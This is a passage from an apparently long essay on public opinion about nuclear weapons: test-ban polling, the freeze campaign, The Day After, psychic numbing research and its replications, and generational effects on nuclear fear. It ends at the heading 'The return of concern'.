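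In surveys from 1955 and 1956, many people opposed a unilateral halt to hydrogen bomb tests but supported a mutual one. When interviewers asked whether the United States should stop testing, 15 percent said yes and 80 percent said no. Interviewers then asked those who had said no about an agreement by all countries, including the Soviet Union, to stop, and 62 percent of them, or about half of the whole sample, said it would be a good idea. Together with the 15 percent who wanted to stop in any case, that makes 65 percent who would probably have accepted a mutual ban.

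Fallout turned fewer people against nuclear testing than campaigners had hoped. By 1957 a slim majority of Americans considered it a danger, but in later surveys only 10 to 20 percent gave it as a reason to stop testing or support a ban. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, stressed fallout and did not make clear that a halt to American tests would depend on a Soviet one. Eisenhower attacked the proposal as unilateral and won easily. Graham argues that antinuclear groups made the same mistake and so concealed how popular a mutual ban was.

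Graham accepts that fallout set the terms of the public debate, but not that it explains public support for a treaty. This view probably understates what the fallout campaign achieved. A person who named trust or peace as the main reason for supporting a ban might never have considered one without the controversy over fallout.

### The freeze and the European missiles

Protest declined after the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and revived in the late 1970s as relations between the superpowers worsened. The movement's new American leader was Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst who had started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. An excerpt from a book on the campaign, published by Macmillan, traces Forsberg's approach to the discovery that, in the earlier test ban talks, Washington had insisted on seven inspections a year and Moscow had offered three.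 Forsberg wondered why they had not settled on five.

In 1979 Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* quotes the call for an "immediate, mutual freeze". By asking for a mutual freeze, Forsberg avoided Stevenson's mistake, and the proposal was simple enough for people to support without understanding the details of each missile.

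The public was also frightened. In a Gallup poll in September 1981, 70 percent of Americans considered nuclear war a real possibility, and 30 percent thought the chances were good or that war was certain, according to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of a history of the movement. A nuclear freeze soon had the support of 70 to 80 percent of the public, though many supporters doubted that Moscow would comply. In the autumn of 1982, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot.

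On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people, fewer than one American in 200, marched against nuclear weapons in New York. It was the largest demonstration in American history at the time. The White House was worried enough about the campaign's influence on public opinion to set up a group that spring to counter it.

In Western Europe, people protested mainly against NATO's decision of December 1979 to deploy new American missiles if talks with the Soviet Union failed. In Britain, the government's civil defence advice helped the campaign. In 1980 the historian E. P. Thompson answered the official booklet *Protect and Survive* with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*. He argued that such advice could not protect people and made nuclear war easier to contemplate, and that the only real protection was to get rid of the weapons. The same year, he and others launched an appeal for a Europe free of nuclear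 weapons "from Poland to Portugal", which asked both NATO and the Soviet Union to remove their missiles.

The pamphlet offered something else to do for readers who did not believe that doors leaned against a wall would protect them. CND grew from a few thousand national members in 1979 to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s, although the missiles and the government's defence policy probably contributed more to this growth than any one publication. Wittner estimates that five million people in various countries joined antinuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983. The first of the American missiles arrived in Europe that November.

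### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. The film does not make clear which side starts the war. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, with 62 percent of the households watching television at the time tuned to it. Other estimates are lower, but there is no dispute that a very large share of the country watched it that evening.

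Supporters and opponents of a nuclear freeze both expected *The Day After* to change minds. Freeze groups organised viewing parties, vigils and discussions, and one set up a free telephone line, 800-NUCLEAR, for people who wanted to get involved. Conservatives warned of hysteria, much as officials had worried about *On the Beach*. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes a White House plan to supply officials and friendly columnists with arguments so that viewers would come away supporting Reagan's policies.

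Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, so they could treat the film as a natural experiment, comparing people before and after an event the researchers did not control. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people two weeks beforehand, then questioned the same people again afterwards, as NORC had done in Illinois.

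According to Fiske, who reviewed dozens of these studies, the film's clearest effect was to make people think about nuclear war more, though this faded within several weeks. They also became gloomier about their own chances of surviving an attack, the food, shelter and medical care that would be available afterwards, and whether the country could rebuild. Some people were more worried for at least a couple of weeks.

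*The Day After* did not measurably change views on policy. Fiske cites more than a dozen reports on national, local and classroom samples that found no effect on support for arms control or defence spending. Crossen and colleagues found an unexpected rise in support for Reagan. In *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”* (2018), the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility says that the film had a major role in shaping public opinion about nuclear weapons. The surveys support that claim only for people's expectations of what a war would be like.

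One likely reason is that support for a freeze was already so high that it had little room to grow. Another is that the film did not show how to prevent a war. In the televised discussion that followed, an audience member asked whether everything in the film would still be possible under a freeze. It would have been, because a freeze would have left tens of thousands of warheads in place. A supporter of deterrence could also watch the same scenes and conclude that the United States needed a strong arsenal to prevent them. Secretary of State George Shultz made this argument on ABC within minutes of the film's ending.

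The timing may also have limited the effect. Powell finds that fear of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982, and the Senate had rejected a freeze resolution shortly before the broadcast.

The film's effect is hard to measure because people chose whether to watch it, and those who did not still saw weeks of news about it. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in both groups, so the publicity seems to have caused much of the change. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would therefore miss part of the effect. The film could also have influenced a few future activists without changing a national average.

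In Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, people felt less able to help prevent a war after the film was broadcast, but were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched. Fiske's earlier review had found essentially no effect on how able people felt to help. If the survey result is right, alarm can increase people's intention to act even as their confidence falls. But people who contacted antinuclear groups after the broadcast mostly wanted information, and no new mass movement followed.

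### Whether protest changed policy

The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, makes the fullest case that the movement changed policy. His best evidence is what officials said in private or later admitted. In 1957, when weapons scientists urged Eisenhower to keep testing, he replied that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The following year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, and none of them resumed until the autumn of 1961.

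Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later agreed that world opinion was mainly responsible for the 1963 treaty. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling most of the credit for persuading Kennedy.

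Graham agrees that public opinion influenced the test ban but gives much less credit to the protesters. After the fallout controversy of 1954, Eisenhower ordered a study and then confirmed his opposition to a ban. He changed his position only in 1957 and 1958. By then the United States had shown that it could test large weapons underground, the ban's most powerful opponent in the government was leaving, and the administration's own polls showed that people would support a mutual agreement. The Cuban crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger reason to negotiate, but it did not change what the public wanted.

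Graham holds activists indirectly responsible for the treaty's main weakness, that it allowed underground tests. They had pressed for a halt to testing without a treaty, which few Americans supported. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, 89 percent of people in a Minnesota poll backed Kennedy's decision to do the same. Graham thinks a campaign for a mutual ban might have shown Kennedy in time that the public would accept a complete ban. This is possible, but the superpowers also disagreed about inspections, which better campaigning in America would not have settled.

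Graham concludes from the four cases that public opinion rarely influences policy when less than half the public agrees. At 60 to 69 percent, it can overcome powerful opposition inside the government, and at 70 to 79 percent it practically decides the matter. The freeze fits this pattern poorly, because it had 70 to 80 percent support but never became policy. Graham's explanation is that the movement arose when Reagan dropped strategic arms control and faded when he resumed talks. If so, the public may have wanted negotiations more than a freeze, and Reagan could satisfy much of the demand without accepting the proposal.

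The European protests had a clearer effect on what Reagan offered. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner quotes Reagan's recollection that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". Richard Burt, a State Department official, told an activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

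But several officials recalled that the proposal's designers expected Moscow to refuse, which would make it easier to deploy the missiles. Moscow did refuse, and deployment went ahead despite the largest demonstrations of the period. In the short term, the government used the protesters' own demand to defeat them. The proposal became a treaty in 1987 because Gorbachev accepted it, and by then Washington could hardly reject its own offer.

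Wittner argues that the movement influenced Gorbachev too. He met antinuclear doctors and scientists, and continued a halt in Soviet tests on the advice of one of them, the American cardiologist Bernard Lown. In February 1987 he told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that dropping his demand for limits on American missile defence would be a response to world opinion. Yet Gorbachev also wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and end his country's isolation, and earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same Western protests without making such concessions. Protesters may have supplied ideas and arguments, but their influence depended on a leader willing to use them.

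Reagan's tone began to change before Gorbachev took power. In October 1983 he told Shultz that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons, and in January 1984 he called publicly for better relations with Moscow. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, attributes a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy to the events of that autumn, including the film, which Reagan had watched before the broadcast and found deeply depressing. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on policy, since Reagan still deployed the missiles and sped up research on missile defence. They disagree partly over whether to judge the change by what Reagan said or by what he did with weapons. Reagan also had an election to win in 1984 and had just been through the most dangerous months of his presidency, and nobody can isolate the effect of protest from these pressures.

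The same problem affects Wittner's broader argument that governments were most active in arms control when protest was strongest. Crises and new weapons alarm both citizens and leaders, so protest and arms control efforts could increase together even if protest had no effect. When Wittner presented this argument at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, two commentators accepted that the movement mattered but questioned how much. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the historian David Patterson called the movement one of several important influences. Stan Riveles, a former arms control negotiator, said that officials responded to it daily but had wide freedom to act and tried to shape public opinion themselves.

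The officials' statements are good evidence that protest pushed governments to negotiate and affected what they proposed. They are much weaker evidence for Wittner's larger claim that the movement prevented nuclear war, because most concern tests, treaties and missile deployments rather than decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons.

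## Why a constant danger came to seem normal

Public interest in nuclear weapons fell sharply after the test ban treaty of 1963. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, according to Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy*. In 1965 only 16 percent did, and the subject soon dropped off the list of urgent problems. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded in the spring of 1964 after only 25 turned up. A sociologist who studied students' attitudes concluded in 1973 that the atom bomb was "a dead issue".

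Meanwhile, the superpowers kept developing their arsenals. They moved their tests underground and learned to fit one missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, though the earlier period included a halt of almost three years.

The two survey figures may exaggerate the change. Boyer cites two publications for them, a study of Americans' hopes and fears and a collection of Gallup polls, so they may come from different questions. People were no less likely to expect a world war in 1965 than in 1959, but nuclear war had become less prominent in their minds. Magazines also published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963.

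### Psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton developed the idea of psychic numbing from interviews with survivors of Hiroshima. They had lived among the dead and dying, and many feared that the harm would never end. Scientific American's *Twins of the Apocalypse* describes rumours that nothing would grow in the city again and nobody could live there for 75 years. Lifton concluded that survivors had carried on by shutting off much of their feeling.

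Lifton then applied the idea to people who had only been threatened. In his view, people can normally bear the thought of their own death because they expect something of themselves to live on in their children, their work or nature. A nuclear war might destroy all of these, so people deaden their feelings about it to get on with their lives. The fear remains underneath, and Lifton thought it might help to explain short-lived relationships and a revival of interest in the occult. He also suggested that Americans avoided feeling partly because they did not want to face their moral responsibility for Hiroshima, according to extracts in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*.

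The theory is weakest where it extends from survivors to the general public, because most Americans had only heard about the kind of overwhelming event that survivors had been through. A person who feels little about nuclear war may have buried the feeling or may never have had it, and an observer cannot tell which. Short relationships and occultism have too many other possible causes to show which explanation is right.

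The British psychoanalyst Hanna Segal offered clinical evidence for a similar idea. In 1985 she argued that people knew a nuclear war was possible but also denied it (discussed in Proctor, *Splitting Atomic Minds*, 2024). She called this splitting, in which one part of the mind accepts reality and another detaches from it. Segal also thought that groups could behave madly even if their members were sane, though she accepted that a theory about individuals does not simply carry over to groups.

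In a 1986 paper, Segal described two patients. Mrs A. was obsessed with the possibility of nuclear war and angry with herself for avoiding a CND meeting because she feared a friend's disapproval. When Segal asked about a coming break in their sessions, Mrs A. said she wished she could push a button and make the last session disappear. Segal interpreted this as a wish to destroy the world and herself, and reported that the interpretation brought Mrs A. lasting relief. Mr D. dreamed of a place full of nearly dead people, including his parents, with nuclear weapons around it that would go off if anyone approached.

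Case reports like these can suggest how a mind might deal with a threat, but they can't show how common that response is. Segal supplied the interpretation and also judged whether it helped. Mrs A. is also a poor example of numbing, because she thought about nuclear war constantly. Proctor objects that in both cases Segal treated the war as a symbol of the patient's own destructiveness and hardly considered it as a real danger.

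Boyer found psychic numbing suggestive, but he objected that a constant mental defence cannot explain attention that rises and falls. If the threat itself numbs people, Americans should have been as numb in 1961 as they were in 1971. Lifton believed that numbing could lift, and *Beyond psychic numbing*, his article from the early 1980s, finds hope in the public awareness that was feeding the new antinuclear movement. But the theory alone cannot explain why that awareness grew then and not ten years earlier. Boyer rejected a second popular explanation, the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors, for the same reason, since they had been powerful throughout.

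### What changed after 1963

Boyer looked for causes specific to the period, and the first was that the danger seemed to be receding. Treaties to stop the spread of nuclear weapons followed the test ban, and in 1972 further agreements limited missiles and missile defences. Critics called these agreements cosmetic because they left the main competition in weapons technology untouched. Boyer largely agreed, but thought the public had some reason to relax because relations between the superpowers had improved.

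The danger also became harder to see. Underground tests put no radioactive strontium in milk and produced no mushroom clouds for television to show. The government said less about civil defence, memories of Hiroshima faded, and novelists and film-makers turned to other subjects. Bernard Baruch, who presented the first American plan for international control of the bomb, had already warned in 1946 that time "habituates us to existing conditions".

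Boyer's third reason is the promise of nuclear power, which he suggests offset fear of the bomb. The United States had 37 nuclear power plants by 1973, and Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap electricity and medical wonders. In 1967 he gave a speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" and answered no without mentioning weapons. This is Boyer's least convincing reason, because his evidence is mostly what officials and magazines said, and he cites no survey showing that people who liked nuclear power worried less about war.

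Nuclear strategy, meanwhile, had become both harder to understand and more reassuring. Specialists at research institutes such as RAND developed it using game theory and computer simulations, often with secret data, so even well-informed citizens found it difficult to join the debate. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara publicly explained the policy of "assured destruction", under which the United States would always be able to destroy the Soviet Union after absorbing a first attack. If the policy worked, huge arsenals could remain unused for ever. Both changes would have calmed people, the first by making them feel that they had no say and the second by offering a convincing theory of deterrence that gave them less to fear.

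Lastly, the Vietnam War competed with the nuclear threat for attention. When Gallup asked people in 1969 to name the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. The agenda for a July 1966 board meeting of the antinuclear group SANE was devoted to Vietnam and related matters, except for the ninth item, which covered disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons. SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969.

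The Vietnam War cannot have started the decline, because student activists at the University of Wisconsin abandoned the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963, well over a year before the major American escalation. Boyer partly blames the politics of the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s. Its leading organisation, Students for a Democratic Society, assumed that the managers in Washington were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war, and put its effort into poverty and civil rights. The group's organisers in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race. The British antinuclear movement also faded in the mid-1960s as protest against the Vietnam War grew, although Britain had no troops fighting there.

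### The language of strategy

Boyer thought the specialists' vocabulary also made nuclear war seem less real. It was full of abbreviations, and the missiles had names such as Polaris, Minuteman and Hound Dog, which called to mind stars, American history and slang. The feminist scholar Carol Cohn later studied this language. She attended a summer course on nuclear strategy in 1984, then spent a year among the specialists, joining in their discussions.

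In her 1987 article "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals", Cohn describes experts who spoke of "countervalue" attacks when they meant attacks on cities, and of "collateral damage" when they meant dead civilians. She learned to talk this way and enjoyed it, partly because it gave her a feeling of control. But she found it increasingly hard to express the concerns she had arrived with. The experts' concepts mostly dealt with weapons and whether they would survive an attack, so they gave her little way to talk about people. When she used ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant.

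Cohn's study is participant observation, in which a researcher joins a group to understand it. This method is good at showing how a way of speaking affects the people who use it, including the researcher. But the study can't show how much the language changed anyone's decisions, because Cohn had no comparable group of experts who planned nuclear war in plain words. People who were already comfortable with the subject may also have been more likely to enter the profession. Her findings apply more to strategists than to the public, most of whom never learned the language.

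### Large numbers of victims

Psychologists now often use "psychic numbing" in a second sense, to mean that concern weakens as the number of victims grows. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on charts and graphs, defines the term this way but credits it to Lifton. Lifton described people protecting themselves from a feeling that would be too strong, whereas in the newer theory the feeling is too weak to begin with.

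The psychologist Paul Slovic did most to develop the second idea. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he compares our response to deaths with our perception of light. The brightness a person perceives grows more slowly than the intensity of the light, roughly following the formula

perceived strength = (actual strength)ᵇ

where b is less than 1. If b is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If people felt about deaths in the same way, a war that killed 100 million would seem only ten times as bad as one that killed a million. Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead.

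For *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Slovic infers that people valued saving 9,000 lives in the smaller group more than saving 90,000 in the larger one. But participants may have been judging the institute's performance, since saving 60 percent of patients looks more impressive than saving a third. In two other experiments in the study, people considered saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer were at risk.

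Slovic also argues that compassion can shrink as the number of victims grows. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic let participants give up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave far more than people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift to $1.43, which was not reliably more than the $1.14 given by people who read only the statistics.

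The decline may begin with the second victim. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 crowns they would give to one child or to two. The students offered an average of 37.7 crowns for one child and 26.3 for two. When another 168 students gave real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten if the number of children made no difference.

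Larger studies have often failed to confirm these results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the 1997 experiments with 4,799 people in all. Both repeats of one experiment found numbing, but all three repeats of the other found the opposite, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk. A 2024 attempt to repeat the Rokia study found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications.

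Another experiment tested whether people suppress their compassion, which is closer to Lifton's idea, or have a limited capacity for it. In 2011 Cameron and Payne reported that people felt less compassion for eight children in Darfur than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for money, as if they were avoiding a feeling that could cost them money. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) repeated the test with 1,177 people, about ten times as many. These participants felt more compassion for the eight children than for the one, whether or not they expected the request.

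Culture may matter too. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll found in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions* (2015) that people in Israel with more collectivist values were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. People can also take numbers into account when they compare the options directly. In an earlier Israeli study that Slovic describes, 69 percent of people who had to choose between helping one sick child and helping seven others chose the seven.

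These experiments apply to nuclear war only in part. Their participants decided how much to help strangers already in danger, whereas people thinking about nuclear war are possible victims themselves and have to judge how likely it is and whether anything can prevent it. The research may help explain why an official estimate of 50 million deaths did not seem much worse than one of 10 million. It cannot explain why concern collapsed in the 1960s and returned around 1980, because a nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people in either period.

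### Five explanations of calm

Numbing is only one possible reason for staying calm. People might also get used to a danger that never materialises, which psychologists call habituation. They might feel helpless. They might save their limited attention for matters on which they can make a useful decision, which economists call rational inattention. Or they might correctly believe that the danger has fallen. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

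| Explanation | During a crisis | After new information | When a useful action is offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbing | Fear breaks through, or people shut down further | People avoid it or feel little | Little change until people face the danger |
| Habituation | Fear returns, but less with each similar crisis | Brief interest that soon fades | Little change |
| Helplessness | More fear but little action | More worry but little action | More action |
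| Rational inattention | More attention if there is a decision to make | Little interest unless it affects a decision | More attention and action |
| Lower danger | Fear rises and then falls with the crisis | Concern changes if the news makes war seem more or less likely | Little interest while the danger seems low |

Numbing is the hardest explanation to test because it fits opposite reactions to a crisis. Habituation is also easily confused with Slovic's effect, since deaths often mount as time passes. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020), for example, found that people used less emotional language as daily cases and deaths rose, and interpreted this as numbing to large numbers. But people may instead have been getting used to the pandemic.

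People's reactions to crises suggest that they had not stopped responding to the danger. In the Illinois towns that NORC studied, far more people thought about the bomb during the Cuban crisis than before it. Repeated crises did not clearly weaken the response. More Americans expected a world war during the Berlin crisis of 1961 than after the U-2 incident a year earlier. Even in the quiet years, nuclear war came readily to mind. Boyer writes that many people assumed one had begun when a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, though he gives no count.

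Vivid information about nuclear war apparently affected people only briefly. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards, but Boyer doubts that this lasted, comparing them to drivers who slow down after passing an accident and soon speed up again. *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war more often, but this effect also faded within weeks. That fading fits both habituation and rational inattention. It also fits a belief that the danger was low, because the film made nuclear war more vivid without giving viewers a new reason to think it likely. Numbing fits less well, since so many people chose to watch.

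Offering people something useful to do had a clearer effect. The freeze proposal gave worried people something to support, and those who became active were unusually confident that citizens could make a difference. One woman told the sociologist Sasha Roseneil that she had been afraid to sleep because of nightmares in which nuclear heat burned the skin off her back. The nightmares continued after she joined CND but ended after she took part in a peace camp in Wales. This is a single recollection, quoted by Proctor, but it is what we would expect if feeling helpless had contributed to her fear.

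Helplessness does not explain the timing, however. The test ban was the antinuclear movement's greatest success and should have made people more confident that protest worked, but the movement shrank afterwards. In the late 1970s, worry about nuclear war was rising among American high school seniors before the freeze campaign gave people a way to act.

The decline in public attention after 1963 therefore probably had more to do with a belief that the danger had fallen, the end of visible fallout and, from 1965, competition from Vietnam. Many people still expected a world war in 1965, however, which suggests that the belief was far from universal. Helplessness and rational inattention better explain why even people who thought a nuclear war quite possible seldom did anything about it. Of the two, inattention better explains why most adults said they did not worry much. Some people may well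 have been numb in Lifton's sense, but the rise and fall of public attention can be explained without numbness.

It is harder to say whether people were right to think the danger had fallen. Their conclusion was reasonable given the news, since the superpowers were signing treaties and no longer confronting each other over Berlin or Cuba. But governments kept many accidents and false alarms secret, so the public could not take them into account.

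## Whether the Cold War produced a distinct generation

Public attention to nuclear war rose and fell, but people who grew up in a period of alarm might have carried their fear for life. Two groups of Americans could have formed such a generation. Most of the children who did duck-and-cover drills in the 1950s were born between about 1940 and 1955. The teenagers who worried about nuclear war in the early 1980s were born in the 1960s, mostly too late for the drills. When ABC broadcast *The Day After* in 1983, the people who had done the drills as children were roughly 28 to 43, and many were parents.

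### Age, period and cohort effects

Older and younger people can give different answers to a survey for several reasons. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older. A period effect changes people of all ages at once, as a crisis does. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, such as a fear that someone acquires at 15 and never loses. A distinct nuclear generation would be a cohort effect.

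Surveys alone cannot fully separate the effects of age, birth cohort and historical period, because a person's age always equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Suppose that in 1980, 40 percent of 30-year-olds and 30 percent of 40-year-olds feared nuclear war, and that a survey in 1990 produced the same two figures. These results could mean that people become less afraid as they age. They would fit equally well if each cohort were ten points more afraid than the one born a decade earlier, and everyone became ten points less afraid during the 1980s.

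More surveys would not settle the matter. If fear depends on the three factors in a straight-line way, then

fear = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Adding any number k to a and c, and subtracting it from p, changes the prediction by k × (age − year + birth year), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of effects therefore fit the data equally well, and researchers need other information to choose between them.

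The speed of a change is often enough to rule out generational replacement as its main cause. Between March 1951 and August 1959, the share of American adults who expected another world war fell from 76 to 19 percent. Generations replace one another much more slowly. According to Kiley (2026), in *9/11 memories remain vivid in the U.S. 25 years later*, only 10 percent of American adults today were born after the attacks of September 2001. Even if a fifth of the adults of 1959 had grown up since 1951 and none of them expected a war, the share would still have been about 61 percent unless older people had changed their minds. The share then nearly tripled over the next two years while everyone continued to grow older, so ageing cannot explain the fall either, and the large swings of the 1950s were period effects.

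### What people remember from their youth

The best evidence that growing up at a particular time has a lasting effect comes from research on memory. Schuman and Scott (1989), in *Generations and Collective Memories*, asked a national sample of Americans which events or changes of the past 50 years seemed especially important. People of different ages named different events, and tended to name those from their own adolescence or early adulthood.

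In *Cohorts, Chronology, and Collective Memories*, Schuman and Rodgers (2004) compared the 1985 survey with new surveys from 2000 and from the months after 9/11. President Kennedy's assassination shows the pattern most clearly. In 1985, the odds of naming it were three times as high for people who had been between 12 and 29 when he died as for everyone else. People who had been over 30 rarely named it, although they had lived through it too. The same cohorts still stood out in 2000, when they were 15 years older, so an age effect is unlikely to explain the difference.

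The table gives the percentage of people who named each event or change as one of the two most important.

| | 1985 | 2000 | After 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 26.0 | 19.7 | 28.2 |
| Vietnam War | 19.6 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| Kennedy's assassination | 7.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Concern over nuclear war | 7.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| End of communism and the Cold War | – | 10.6 | 3.2 |

Younger people were the most likely to name nuclear war in 1985. We would expect the opposite if the drills of the 1950s had had the most lasting effect. Schuman and Rodgers suggest that the arms race of the 1980s and Reagan's widely publicised 1983 speech on missile defence made the threat new to the young. By 2000 most of those young people were in their thirties, and the researchers found no link between birth year and naming nuclear war. But only about 43 of the 3,884 people in that survey named it, too few to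 reveal a modest difference between cohorts.

The question also suits nuclear war badly, because it asks about events and the war never happened. Some people with strong memories of the threat may have named the end of the Cold War instead. People born between 1960 and 1979 were the most likely to name it, as the theory predicts. A second, smaller peak appeared among people born between 1938 and 1957, who include nearly all the children who took part in the drills. Schuman and Rodgers speculate that these people were more sensitive to the end of the Soviet threat because they had entered adolescence soon after it began. The second peak is probably the best sign that the early Cold War marked a generation, but it shows only that these people thought the end of the Cold War was important, not that they had been more afraid.

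A threat that people know mainly from the news may leave a weaker memory than one they experience directly. American bombers had heavily damaged Yokohama, and in a 1991 survey there, more than 90 percent of residents old enough to have lived through the Second World War named the war as important. Schuman and Rodgers note that elderly residents rarely mentioned Hiroshima, though they had doubtless heard about it.

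A strong memory does not necessarily produce a shared opinion. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period* draws on nine American surveys from 1985 to 2010 and others from six countries. It largely confirms that people recall events from their youth, but finds mixed evidence that those events shaped their attitudes to the Gulf War and the invasion of Iraq.

### Fear and the use of force

Surveys from the 1980s do not show the large differences by age that would be expected if the Cold War had produced a distinctly fearful generation. Fiske found that adults of different ages had surprisingly similar beliefs about nuclear war. Support for a nuclear freeze hardly varied with age either, and older and younger people were about equally likely to be activists.

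The main exception was the use of nuclear weapons, which older people were more willing to accept. Fiske calls this a "nuclear generation gap" and suggests that major political events around adolescence shape people's attitudes to force. That would be a cohort effect, but the Cold War did not necessarily cause it. A person who was 60 in 1985 had turned 20 at the end of the Second World War, when most Americans approved of the atomic bombings. People may also become more accepting of force as they age, which a survey from a single year cannot rule out.

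Monitoring the Future surveyed high school seniors every year, so ageing cannot explain the rise in worry it recorded among them between 1976 and 1982. The seniors of 1982 were born only six years after those of 1976, however, and adults were becoming alarmed at the same time, so most of the rise was probably a period effect. Finding out whether it left a permanent difference would require following those teenagers into middle age.

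### Opinion after the Soviet collapse

In the 1990s researchers could compare people who had grown up during the Cold War with those too young to have done so. Herron, Jenkins-Smith and Hughes (2000) describe national surveys from 1993 to 1999 in *Mass and Elite Views on Nuclear Security*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. In the last of these surveys, older people valued nuclear deterrence more highly, but the difference was small. A 70-year-old rated its importance about one point out of ten higher than a 20-year-old did, and age explained only about 1 percent of the variation between people.

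The researchers looked for a cohort effect by comparing people aged 18 to 21 in 1995 with people who were that age in 1999. The older cohort had been 14 to 17 when the Soviet Union dissolved, and the younger one 10 to 13. They found no significant difference in how much the two cohorts valued deterrence. They also found no significant change in the older cohort's answers between 1995 and 1999.

Herron and colleagues found no evidence of a cohort effect so far, but add that one might take longer to appear. Their test was also weak. Everyone they compared had turned 18 after the Cold War ended, so the test could not show how these people differed from those who had been adults during it. The 1999 survey probably included only about a hundred people aged 18 to 21. The test also measured how much people valued deterrence, which is different from how much they feared war. People in their forties,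 some of whom would have taken part in civil defence drills as children, gave the highest ratings of the risk from other countries' nuclear weapons, and people under 30 gave the lowest. But the differences between age groups were small and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

*Trends in Nuclear Security Assessments* extends the same series to 2003 for the population as a whole. It combines six questions about nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism into a score from 0 to 10. The average score varied by only about a third of a point over the decade and stayed above the midpoint. But people changed their minds about where the danger came from. By 2003, 42 percent rated the threat from China's weapons as high, compared with 21 percent for Russia's.

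The Sandia surveys found this steady concern by asking directly about nuclear risks. Nuclear war nearly disappeared from the lists of important events, but those lists came from an open question, which measures salience. Many Americans seem to have gone on considering nuclear weapons dangerous without often thinking about them. The Sandia series began 18 months after the Soviet Union broke up, so it would have missed any sudden fall in concern at the end of the Cold War.

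Polls on the chance of war do show such a fall. Gallup asked Americans how likely the United States was to get into a nuclear war within ten years. Moore reports the results up to June 1998 in *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*. The table adds a YouGov poll from autumn 2025 that asked about the same prospect.

| Date | Likely (%) | Unlikely (%) |
|---|---|---|
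| April 1982 | 48 | 45 |
| 1991 | 28 | 69 |
| June 1998 | 37 | 61 |
| October–November 2025 | 46 | 37 |

The 1998 poll came a few weeks after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Most respondents expected some other countries to use nuclear weapons against each other within ten years, but not the United States.

### The return of concern

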